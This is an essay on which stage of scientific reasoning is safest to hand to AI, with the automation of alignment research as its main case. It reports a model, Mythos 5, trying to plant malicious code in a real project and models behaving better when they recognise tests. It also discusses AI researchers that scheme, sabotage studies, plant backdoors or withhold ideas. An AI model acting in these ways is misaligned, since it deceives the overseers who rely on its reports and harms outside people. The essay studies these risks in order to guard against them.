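# Which Stage of Scientific Reasoning Is Safest to Hand to AI Systems

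## The three stages of scientific reasoning and what safe delegation means

Scientific reasoning takes a researcher from a puzzling observation to a conclusion about what explains it. It has three stages. In hypothesis generation, researchers propose explanations or methods and choose which to pursue. In deriving predictions, they work out what they should observe if a hypothesis is true, and which test would distinguish it from its rivals. In weighing evidence, they judge how far the results support or undermine the hypothesis, and combine many results into one conclusion.

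Machines can carry out all three stages. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the history back to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish among them, ran those experiments and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. Systems built on large language models now attempt the same cycle in many more fields. King thinks machines can already do each part of science and that the open problem is how to join the parts together.

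One of those fields is alignment research, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines as the study of how to make an AI model reliably act as intended and respect the limits people set for it. Laboratories want to automate it because few people can do it well, and because AI already speeds up the work that makes models more capable, so safety research at human speed would fall behind. But an AI system doing this research may have the faults the research is meant to find. A laboratory that cannot check everything therefore has to decide which stage to hand over first.

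### Peirce, Reichenbach and where the boundaries lie

The three-part division goes back to the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Peirce began with three forms of argument, which he illustrated with balls in an urn. Someone who knows that every ball in the urn is red and concludes that a handful drawn from it is red is using deduction. Someone who draws a red handful and concludes that every ball in the urn is red is using induction. Someone who knows that the urn holds only red balls, finds a red handful, and guesses that it came from the urn is using abduction.

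The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains that Peirce later turned the three forms into phases of a method. After something surprising happens, abduction supplies a conjecture that would make it unsurprising. Deduction then derives what else must be true if the conjecture is true. Induction, a word Peirce used very broadly in his late work, covers all of the testing. If the predictions hold, the inquirer goes back to deduction and derives more of them. If they fail, the inquirer returns to abduction for a new hypothesis, which must explain both the original surprise and the result of the failed test.

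Peirce's "induction" is too broad for deciding what to delegate, because it covers both running an experiment and judging the result. A contaminated sample or a crashed training run is a failure of execution, and a laboratory can hand the work of running experiments to a technician or a robot without handing over any of the reasoning. Designing the test, however, belongs with deriving predictions. Peirce's drafts support this. In one leaf on the transcription site FromThePage, Peirce describes the second stage as a search for predictions under conditions "capable of being found or brought about", and specifying which conditions to bring about means designing a test.

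Peirce also described how each stage can go wrong. On another leaf of the draft, he writes that abduction "does not afford security", though it is the only source of new ideas. Deduction, done correctly, must reach a true conclusion. According to FromThePage's *MS 841 (1908)*, induction can mislead at any given moment, but an inquirer who persists with it will shrink the error below any chosen size. This ranking assumes that the inquirer wants the truth and has time to keep looking. It does not address whether a second person would spot a mistake in the finished work.

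In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) drew a coarser distinction between the context of discovery, which is how people actually think, and the context of justification, which is the orderly form in which they present their thinking to others. His example is the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they publish it. Generating hypotheses belongs to discovery, while deriving predictions and weighing evidence belong to justification, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* also places deduction and induction. The two contexts need not occur in sequence, since a scientist may assess an idea while still working it out.

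Some philosophers insert a middle step called pursuit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes as the further development of an idea that looks promising. Here, choosing what to pursue counts as part of hypothesis generation, and an old argument supports keeping the two together. In Peirce's formula for abduction, roughly, we observe a surprising fact C, C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so we have reason to suspect A. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that A already appears in the premises, so the formula cannot describe how anyone comes up with A. It seems closer to a description of how people filter ideas they already have. An AI system that thinks of ten explanations and recommends two has both generated and filtered, and its user may never see the other eight.

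Reichenbach's distinction gives some reason for optimism about letting even an untrustworthy machine propose hypotheses. If an idea's merit doesn't depend on its source, tests can separate the good hypotheses from the bad. The verification-generation asymmetry is a broader version of this idea, claiming that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it. But tests can only evaluate hypotheses that someone has proposed.

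### One hypothesis carried through the stages

In 2026 AISI and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested. Newer models behaved better, and the two organisations disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the rival explanations are that training improved and that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the safety tests as tests. The second explanation matters because, as Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a safety test is informative only if a model behaves similarly in the test and in ordinary use. They cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model because the model remarked too often that it was being evaluated.

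If the hypothesis is true, misbehaviour should rise when researchers remove the cues by which the model recognises a test. This prediction is hard to make precise because it depends on an auxiliary assumption, a background claim about which cues matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of scenarios in which an AI agent might act against its operators, found that awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is. If an experimenter made only the scenario more realistic, the model might still recognise the test and behave the same way, and the experimenter might wrongly reject the hypothesis.

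Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. They usually do this with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal activations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with the direction for "refuse this request". If so, steering would make the model comply with harmful requests whether or not awareness had anything to do with it, and a drop in refusals would not show that awareness was the cause. To test whether it was, researchers have to suppress the awareness while leaving the refusal signal alone.

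Feng and colleagues found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differs most when a model is writing that it may be under test, and fixed each at its average level from the rest of the model's reasoning. In their main experiments, models had mentioned being tested in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of runs, and the intervention cut this to at most 1.4 per cent. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals of harmful requests also fell, as expected if awareness of testing makes a model refuse more. But the written remarks about testing accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of that fall. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that lies along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back. So roughly half of the apparent effect of awareness came from the intervention acting directly on refusal. The remainder might come from recognition that the model never puts into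 words, or from something else those neurons do.

The other results are just as hard to combine. Heidari and colleagues, who call the evidence mixed, list two studies that favour the hypothesis. In one, stated awareness raised refusal rates in the model Kimi K2.5. In the other, reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that test awareness significantly affects safety behaviour, but that the effect differs between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes effects in this line of work that vary even in direction.

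During an AISI security evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and attacked. The model behaved worse when it believed it was being tested, but it is unclear how much this belief explains, since it also attacked in situations where it told the investigators, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

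Awareness of being evaluated is also hard to measure. Most studies detect it by reading what a model writes, and Donnelly and colleagues treat the resulting rates as a lower bound. They give the example of two Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated spontaneously only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Reading the activations does not resolve the problem either. Across six models, Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal on a given prompt barely correlated with what the model went on to state (below 0.19 in every case).

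The general hypothesis seems to fail, but a narrower one survives. In some models and tests, recognising the test improves measured behaviour, though probably by less than the plain steering experiments suggest. The next step is to return to Peirce's first phase and ask why suspicion of a test makes one model behave better and another worse. The answer may depend on what the model takes the test to be about. If it interprets the test as an examination of its conduct, it has a reason to behave, but it may see no reason to hold back if it interprets the test as a hacking exercise with imaginary victims. This explanation is a conjecture, and nobody should believe it before deriving a prediction from it.

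### When a stage is safe to hand over

Suppose a laboratory gave one of these stages to an AI system. How safe that is depends on three quantities: how often the AI errs (*e*), how likely a person is to notice an error (*d*), and what an unnoticed error costs (*c*). The expected loss per task is

*e* × (1 − *d*) × *c*

and a stage is safer to hand over the smaller this product is. The figures below are invented, with costs in days of lost work.

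| Stage | Errors per 100 tasks | Chance that a person notices | Cost of an unnoticed error | Expected loss per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | 40 | 90% | 2 days | 8 days |
| Deriving predictions | 20 | 70% | 5 days | 30 days |
| Weighing evidence | 10 | 40% | 20 days | 120 days |

Hypothesis generation has four times as many errors as weighing evidence but does one fifteenth of the damage, so error rates alone cannot show which stage is safest to delegate. This ranking can easily change. If people notice only 20 per cent of the errors in hypothesis generation, and each unnoticed error wastes 5 days, the loss there rises to 40 × 0.8 × 5 = 160 days, making it the most dangerous stage. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) argues that people should keep the validation of results for now, because current systems can be brittle,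 biased and opaque. Brittleness and bias raise *e*, and opacity lowers *d*, but validation must be compared with the other stages to determine where human attention does the most good.

The time lost per error has to be averaged over only the errors people miss, because these may be worse than the ones they catch. Suppose the ten errors in weighing evidence are eight slips, which waste 5 days each and which people catch half the time, and two wrong verdicts, which waste 80 days each and which nobody catches. The average over all ten errors is 20 days and people miss six of them, so multiplying the two again gives 120 days, but the true loss is 8 × 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 80 = 180 days.

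Safety in this sense is different from competence. If an AI system gets 60 of 100 tasks wrong but its supervisor catches every mistake, the expected loss is zero. The system is safe, though it may well be useless because checking takes time. A system that makes only two errors in 100 tasks would score very well on a benchmark, but if both go unnoticed and each wastes 100 days, the loss is 200 days. Human researchers also make unnoticed errors, so a laboratory deciding whether to delegate at all needs the same three figures for its own staff.

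The formula works best for honest errors, the mistakes of a system that is trying to get the answer right. A laboratory can estimate how common these are from past work, and can plant some to see how many its reviewers find. Sabotage is a deliberate act, by a human or an AI researcher, that leads a study to a wrong conclusion, and estimates from past work may not carry over to it. A saboteur can choose the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice and that do the most damage. It can also work faultlessly whenever it suspects a test, which is the awareness hypothesis applied to the researcher instead of the model under study. For King, one advantage of science for AI is that the physical world is not trying to deceive anyone, even if experiments are noisy. In alignment research, both the AI being studied and the AI running the experiment might be trying to deceive.

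An error can also be one of commission, where something in the report is wrong, such as a miscounted refusal rate, or one of omission, where something is missing, such as a hypothesis never proposed or a choice never reported. Either kind can be honest or deliberate. In the awareness example, if an AI altered the refusal counts, a reviewer could find the error by counting again. If the AI never mentioned that steering might act on refusal directly, every sentence in its report would still be true, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the report whether the AI had missed the possibility or deliberately left it out.

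## Theory: when checking an answer is easier than producing it

A laboratory that delegates research has to tell good results from bad ones with the resources it has. People who think it can usually rely on the verification-generation asymmetry, the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If this is true at a given stage, reviewers can examine more of an AI's work for the same effort, and their chance *d* of noticing an error goes up. Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim, and much of the argument about delegating alignment research is about how far it extends beyond the problems they had in mind.

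### Factoring and the class NP

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up the list of primes takes 24 attempts, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes only one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Multiplying them by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a split second, but recovering them from their product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

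The general version concerns yes-or-no questions, such as "does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" A problem of this kind belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there must be a checking program *V*, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input *x*, such that

the answer for *x* is yes ⇔ there is a short certificate *w* for which *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts.

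In the example, *w* is 89 and *V* does one division. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because *V* can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

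The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone who has such a route can present it as the certificate, and a checker can follow it. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every network that has no such route.

Language models can show a similar gap. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained small models on correct and incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, and the models learned to tell the two apart without learning to produce a correct one. But according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several distinct phenomena. Recognising a name in a list, for instance, is a different skill from following a route through a network, so finding a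 gap in one is only weak evidence of a gap in the other.

### Leike's claim about research

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking an answer is easier than producing it in many areas besides formal problems. People can tell who is winning a match without being able to play that well, for example, and can compare phones without being able to build one. Leike concedes that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate, but cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as evidence that reviews still carry a meaningful signal. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews together take perhaps 12. Review committees nevertheless agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94 per cent of the time.

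Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks. Reviewing does seem to extract some information with about one eightieth of the effort of writing. But committees can also agree because they overlook the same errors, and their agreement can't show how many they both missed.

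In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applied the claim directly to alignment research. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution again. This is a good argument that researchers can recognise sound work by their colleagues, but it applies less well to work by AI systems. Colleagues are usually trying to be right, so their proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking sound while being unsound.

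Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that its author can exploit later, by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. When code is too risky to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding its flaws. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. AISI's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes such tasks as lacking clear criteria and subject to systematically flawed human judgement. Leike expected automation to advance through several areas of alignment research where researchers had found ways to measure progress.

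### Programs that halt

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so P ≠ NP supports the asymmetry only where checking is already easy. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives an example where checking is harder. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can verify for every program whether it halts.

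Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide whether every program will halt, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts. A common version of the proof supposes that such a program, H, exists. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, loops forever if H predicts that P will halt, and halts if H predicts that P will loop. H is therefore wrong about P. Halting can also be hard to decide for less contrived programs. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and stops when it finds one, halts only if the conjecture is false, so checking whether it halts is as hard as settling the conjecture.

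A commenter on Wentworth's post reversed the factoring example in the same way. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, such as 89 and 97. But a person who receives only the product, 8,633, has to factor it to confirm that it has this property. The arithmetic is the same as before, and the only difference is whether the factors come with the number.

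Generation is easy in these cases because the producer may choose any example. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the general point that producing something under constraints is harder than producing it freely. Few people want just any program that halts. A program that halts and also schedules a hospital's operations is much harder to write, and the programmer can structure the code so that a reader can see why it halts.

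### Asking for another answer

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher and the main defender of the asymmetry in this debate, replied that a person who delegates work does not have to judge every possible submission. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Verifying a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back. Another commenter argued that verification already means this in the theory of NP, where the checker examines a supplied proof and a program without a usable proof fails.

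Rejecting work that reviewers can't verify also discards some good work. Leike gives the example of an AI that writes code relying on its "intuition" that some number is prime. If the AI can't offer evidence, the reviewers have to reject the code, whether the AI is right or is deliberately inserting a bug. Rejecting correct work makes the system less useful but not less safe, so a laboratory may tolerate many such rejections.

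Wentworth's answer was that people reject only what they find doubtful. An adversary would look for programs that obviously seem to halt and in fact do not. Even without an adversary, as Wentworth objected in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike, choosing the proposals that look best to a reviewer also favours those that fool the reviewer. One participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A document drawn at random from the promising ones is then correct with probability

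2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰,

which is effectively zero. Making the document look still more promising doesn't help, so something other than appearance has to select for truth.

Christiano objected that, by this count, human researchers' proposals would be unsound too, since they come from the same space of documents, yet many are sound. The count fails for people because they write what they think is true rather than drawing documents at random, and a reader relies on that as well as on the text. The count is therefore better read as a measure of how much a reviewer normally takes on trust. That trust needs some other basis when the writer is an AI that might be optimising for approval.

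Christiano also distinguishes "easier than generation" from "easy". He grants that showing an arbitrary piece of software has no security holes is much harder than writing secure software. But a person can usually confirm a correct report of a hole, as a last resort by watching someone carry out the attack, so one AI can search for flaws in another's work while people judge only what it finds. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that if there were flaws people couldn't recognise even when shown them, nobody would have noticed those either. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields where the truth eventually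 comes out, which would at least make the disagreement measurable.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* offers a mathematical parallel. It shows that finding true assertions about a program, such as "this variable is never negative", is harder than checking proposed ones. But it also proves a version of Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, for both tasks. Checking can therefore be easier than finding even when no algorithm can do either in general.

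Wentworth seems right that P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect easy checking in a field where nobody has shown that answers come with certificates that are quick to check, but Christiano also seems right that a customer can often make checking easier than producing by demanding such certificates. A laboratory can require an AI to deliver every derivation with its steps and every result with its data and code, and reject anything else. It could still miss flaws that reviewers do not know to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that most goods in an ordinary house are bad in ways their buyers never notice, so manufacturers have no reason to improve them, and he expects the same of delegated alignment work. One commenter disagreed, saying that learning more about a popular product had mostly revealed merits they would never have thought of. Neither has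 counted how often products have hidden flaws or merits, and household goods are only a loose analogy for research.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research into three kinds by how a reviewer can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, the reviewer asks whether a clear quantitative measure improved, such as how well a language model predicts text or how rarely it cheats on its tasks. In normal science, the reviewer asks whether an experiment was sound, whether the hypothesis fits the other data, and what the hypothesis predicts. Carlsmith puts mathematics in this category because people have strong methods for checking it. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the question by the time someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and forecasts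 of the distant future are the standard examples.

The classification depends on how people can check the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it counts as normal science because others could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating work that researchers can check with experiments or formal methods, mainly because of the historical record. Physics and biology have made clear progress with wide agreement among experts, while philosophers still disagree about most of their large questions. Fields also seem to get weaker as these checks become scarcer. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. Much alignment research is relatively easy to check, since experimenters can alter a model's internals and rerun a test quickly.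 Another team could repeat the intervention that Feng and colleagues made on the neurons linked to evaluation awareness. Using a dozen conflicting studies of that awareness to decide whether a model is safe is closer to conceptual research. Carlsmith says much the same of safety cases, which are developers' arguments that their systems are safe.

Every stage of scientific reasoning includes some work that is easy to check and some that is hard. A hypothesis is easy to judge if an inexpensive experiment can test it, but hard if it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Weighing evidence is easy to check when it involves one number from one experiment, but hard when it requires combining many results that rest on different assumptions.

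Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the checking of the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them.

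This order matters more if the AI might be scheming, meaning covertly working against the people who use it. People normally judge research partly by its source. A code review that catches innocent bugs may be enough if the reviewer has good reason to think the programmer is honest, but with a possible schemer the review must also catch deliberate bugs. Carlsmith notes that the good record of human science comes from fields that seldom faced much sabotage. A schemer could also withhold good ideas, which would leave nothing in the written work for a reviewer to catch.

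### The report that nothing is missing

Wentworth raised a related problem in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one that arises even without scheming. Wentworth had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases them, and found two very different figures, roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. Wentworth's explanation was that one experiment relied on an unstated auxiliary assumption and did not measure what its authors thought it did. Carlsmith replied that if an AI proposed this explanation, people could probably test it, so the case still belongs to normal science.

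An AI has to propose an idea before a researcher can check it. Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether an analysis is missing an important idea. If the AI names one, the researcher can usually check whether it matters. If the AI replies that the analysis looks good, the researcher has nothing specific to check. Wentworth had already seen language models approve models of a subject despite serious conceptual confusions in them.

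The reply "This analysis has a flaw" has a certificate, namely the flaw, just as a network with a Hamiltonian cycle has the cycle. "This analysis has no flaw" is a claim about every possible flaw, like the claim that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle. A commenter on Wentworth's halting post pointed out that "this plan contains no hidden message" is more like a problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates. Ruling out flaws in research is harder in one respect, because a computer with enough time could try every route through a network, but nobody has a list of all the ideas that an analysis might lack.

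Delegation also stops saving work when the AI's list of answers must be complete. Another commenter observed that anyone who can produce a complete list can check someone else's by producing their own and comparing the two. Checking is therefore no harder than producing the list, but it may be no easier. If an AI reports that only five explanations fit the data, a supervisor who wants to be sure has to look for a sixth, which is the work the laboratory wanted to hand over.

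*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models were good at judging whether a given answer was acceptable, but when they had to list all the acceptable answers, they left some out without any warning. Developers often make use of a model's ability to judge by having it generate many answers and then filter them, but filtering can't restore answers the model never generated.

A laboratory can still estimate how many hypotheses are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample on two occasions and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method works for hypotheses. Suppose an AI lists ten hypotheses, a researcher working separately lists six, and five appear on both lists. The AI found five sixths of the researcher's hypotheses. If it found the same share of all the plausible ones, there are about 10 ÷ (5/6) = 12 in total.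 The two lists together contain 11, so about one is missing from both. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If the researcher and the AI learned from the same papers, they will tend to overlook the same hypotheses, and the true number missing will be higher.

Carlsmith replied that this applies to other sciences too. A company that asks an AI for better model designs can't verify that it got the best one, but it can check that the design it got trains more efficiently. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to learn how to get good suggestions from AI systems, and alignment researchers would benefit from the same methods, unless the AI is deliberately withholding ideas. Wentworth roughly agreed, adding that if heavy training fails to make AIs good at conceptual work, they won't be much good at normal science either.

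Carlsmith asked whether alignment research is harder to automate than other research, and the reply shows that it may not be. Whether it is as safe to automate also depends on *c*, the harm from an unnoticed error. A company that misses a better design loses some efficiency and can try again. Carlsmith's essay contrasts this with a flawed safety case, after which a developer might not get a second attempt.

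### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that they have missed no cases. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime takes a few lines and covers infinitely many numbers. A proof checker such as Lean extends this kind of certainty to proofs too long for people to read. Given a statement and a proof in a formal language, it checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This is consistent with Turing's result because the checker does not have to find a proof or decide whether one exists.

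A proof checker gives the same result whether or not the proof's author is honest, so people can rely on the recent machine-checked proofs by AI systems without trusting the systems. Leike gives an AI that proves theorems as an example of a fairly safe tool for alignment research, because a checker accepts only correct proofs. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are free of contradiction, which nobody can prove from within the same system, and the checker's code is correct. Developers reduce the risk of errors in the checker by keeping the code that everyone must trust small and by running proofs through more than one checker.

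People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Grinnell College's *Program Verification* (2007) notes that before anyone can prove a program correct, someone must formally specify what the program may assume and what it must achieve. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must output a list in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list satisfies this, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The proof is valid, but the specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

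For a famous theorem this leaves people with little to do, because the statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof runs to thousands of lines. For most practical questions, the statement is harder to check. Wentworth imagines an AI that formally proves that a certain fridge is the best one for a buyer's long-term values. The buyer could confirm every step and still not know whether the premises described those values correctly. Wentworth also says that, for code written by an outside contractor, stating what one wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program. The difficulty is severe for alignment, because there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model to respect the limits people set for it.

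A proof checker could help researchers derive predictions even in an experimental science, because it would reject any derivation that relied on an unstated premise. In the work on evaluation awareness, a researcher might hypothesise that the model behaves well because it recognises tests, and predict that misbehaviour will rise in more realistic scenarios. To derive that prediction, the researcher would have to state the premise that the model uses realism to recognise tests. The checker could not verify that premise, but a reviewer would see it and could ask for evidence.

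## Theory: which errors escape notice at each stage

A proof checker catches mistakes inside a derivation. Most mistakes in science occur outside the derivation, in the choice of hypotheses, in the premises that connect a hypothesis to an observation, or in the judgement of what a set of results supports. A reviewer can find some of these by spotting a wrong number or a doubtful premise. Others are harder to notice because every sentence in the resulting report is true.

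### Hypotheses that nobody proposes

A bad hypothesis usually does little harm because researchers can test it and drop it, but a good hypothesis that nobody proposes never gets tested. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in science done entirely by people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to today's theories. In its account, the evidence for the reigning theory at each step also supported the theory that later replaced it, which scientists had not yet thought of. Kyle Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have "unconceived alternatives" too, meaning rivals that fit the present evidence about as well but that nobody has thought of yet.

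Some philosophers reject the inference. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival before doubting a theory. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) considers the objection that individual scientists can overlook an alternative that science as a whole does not, and finds two replies to it inadequate. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford gives no evidence that currently accepted theories are likely to have overlooked rivals.

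The objection is less reassuring when AI systems propose the hypotheses. Scientists catch each other's oversights partly because they trained in different places and read different things. A thousand copies of one model had the same training, so they are more likely to overlook the same hypotheses. On the other hand, John Stuart Mill thought people miss hypotheses because nothing in their experience resembles them, and a model that has read far more widely than any person may find resemblances that people can't. Researchers should therefore miss fewer hypotheses if they add an AI's to their own list, but they might miss more if they replace their list with the AI's.

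The harm done by a missing hypothesis depends on what people do without it. In 1846 nobody had conceived of general relativity, but astronomers still used Newton's false theory to find Neptune. A missing hypothesis is more harmful in a safety assessment. If a laboratory wanted to know why its newer models behave better and considered only improvements in training, it could run many careful experiments on training and never ask whether the models recognise the tests. Because the error is an omission, a reviewer would have no particular line of the report to object to.

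### What volume does to a list of findings

An AI system can also propose too many hypotheses. The table compares two programmes that use the same experiment, which detects a real effect four times out of five (80 per cent power) and passes one false hypothesis in twenty by chance (a 5 per cent false-positive rate).

| | 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses tested | 100 | 100 |
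| True hypotheses that pass | 80 | 80 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 45 | 495 |
| Share of passes that are true | 64% | 14% |

The larger programme finds the same 80 truths as the smaller one but produces eleven times as many false positives, even though its individual experiments are just as good. Someone who reads one of its 575 positive results will see a sound method and a respectable significance level, and can't tell from these that the result is probably false. The reader would also need to know how many hypotheses the AI tested and how plausible they were to begin with. If the AI writes up its successes and never mentions the other 9,425 tests, even a careful check of the individual write-ups won't reveal the omission.

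Testing more hypotheses lowers the share of true ones among those that pass only if a smaller proportion are true to begin with. If 10 per cent of the 10,000 hypotheses were true, 800 true and 450 false ones would pass, so 64 per cent of those that passed would still be true. The proportion seems likely to fall, though, when a system tries its most plausible ideas first and then keeps going.

Unlike a missing hypothesis, a false positive can still be caught by repeating the experiment. Repeating all 575 experiments on fresh data, with the same power and threshold, would leave 64 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones, so 72 per cent of the survivors would be true. The laboratory would have to run 575 more experiments and would lose 16 true hypotheses. Repetition also catches only errors that arise by chance, because a flaw in the method would give the same wrong answer again.

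### The premises between a hypothesis and an observation

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. To get from a hypothesis *H* to an observation *O*, a researcher also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and everything else that might interfere:

(*H* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ) → *O*.

If *O* fails to appear, at least one of the premises is false, but logic doesn't show which. Duhem made the argument about physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, and it is now known as the Duhem-Quine problem.

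Astronomers twice saw a planet stray from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. When it was Uranus, they kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. When it was Mercury, they tried the same remedy and postulated a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's mechanics. The philosopher Larry Laudan points out, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, that a revision can be logically possible without being reasonable, but both of these revisions were reasonable when astronomers made them. Astronomers learned which one was right by looking for the predicted planets.

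A reviewer can do something similar with each auxiliary assumption an AI states, so a derived prediction gives the reviewer more to check than a list of hypotheses does.

A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. In the work on evaluation awareness, researchers might rewrite a set of safety tests to remove the cues that a model could recognise, and predict that misbehaviour will rise. Imagine that the rewriting also happens to make the harmful requests look less harmful. Misbehaviour would then probably rise whether or not the model had ever recognised a test. Say the chance of a rise is 0.9 if awareness was holding the misbehaviour down and 0.8 if it was not. Researchers who began at even odds should end up at

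0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent,

so the successful prediction has taught them almost nothing. If they keep the apparent harmfulness fixed, and the chance of a rise without awareness drops to 0.1, the same success takes them to 90 per cent.

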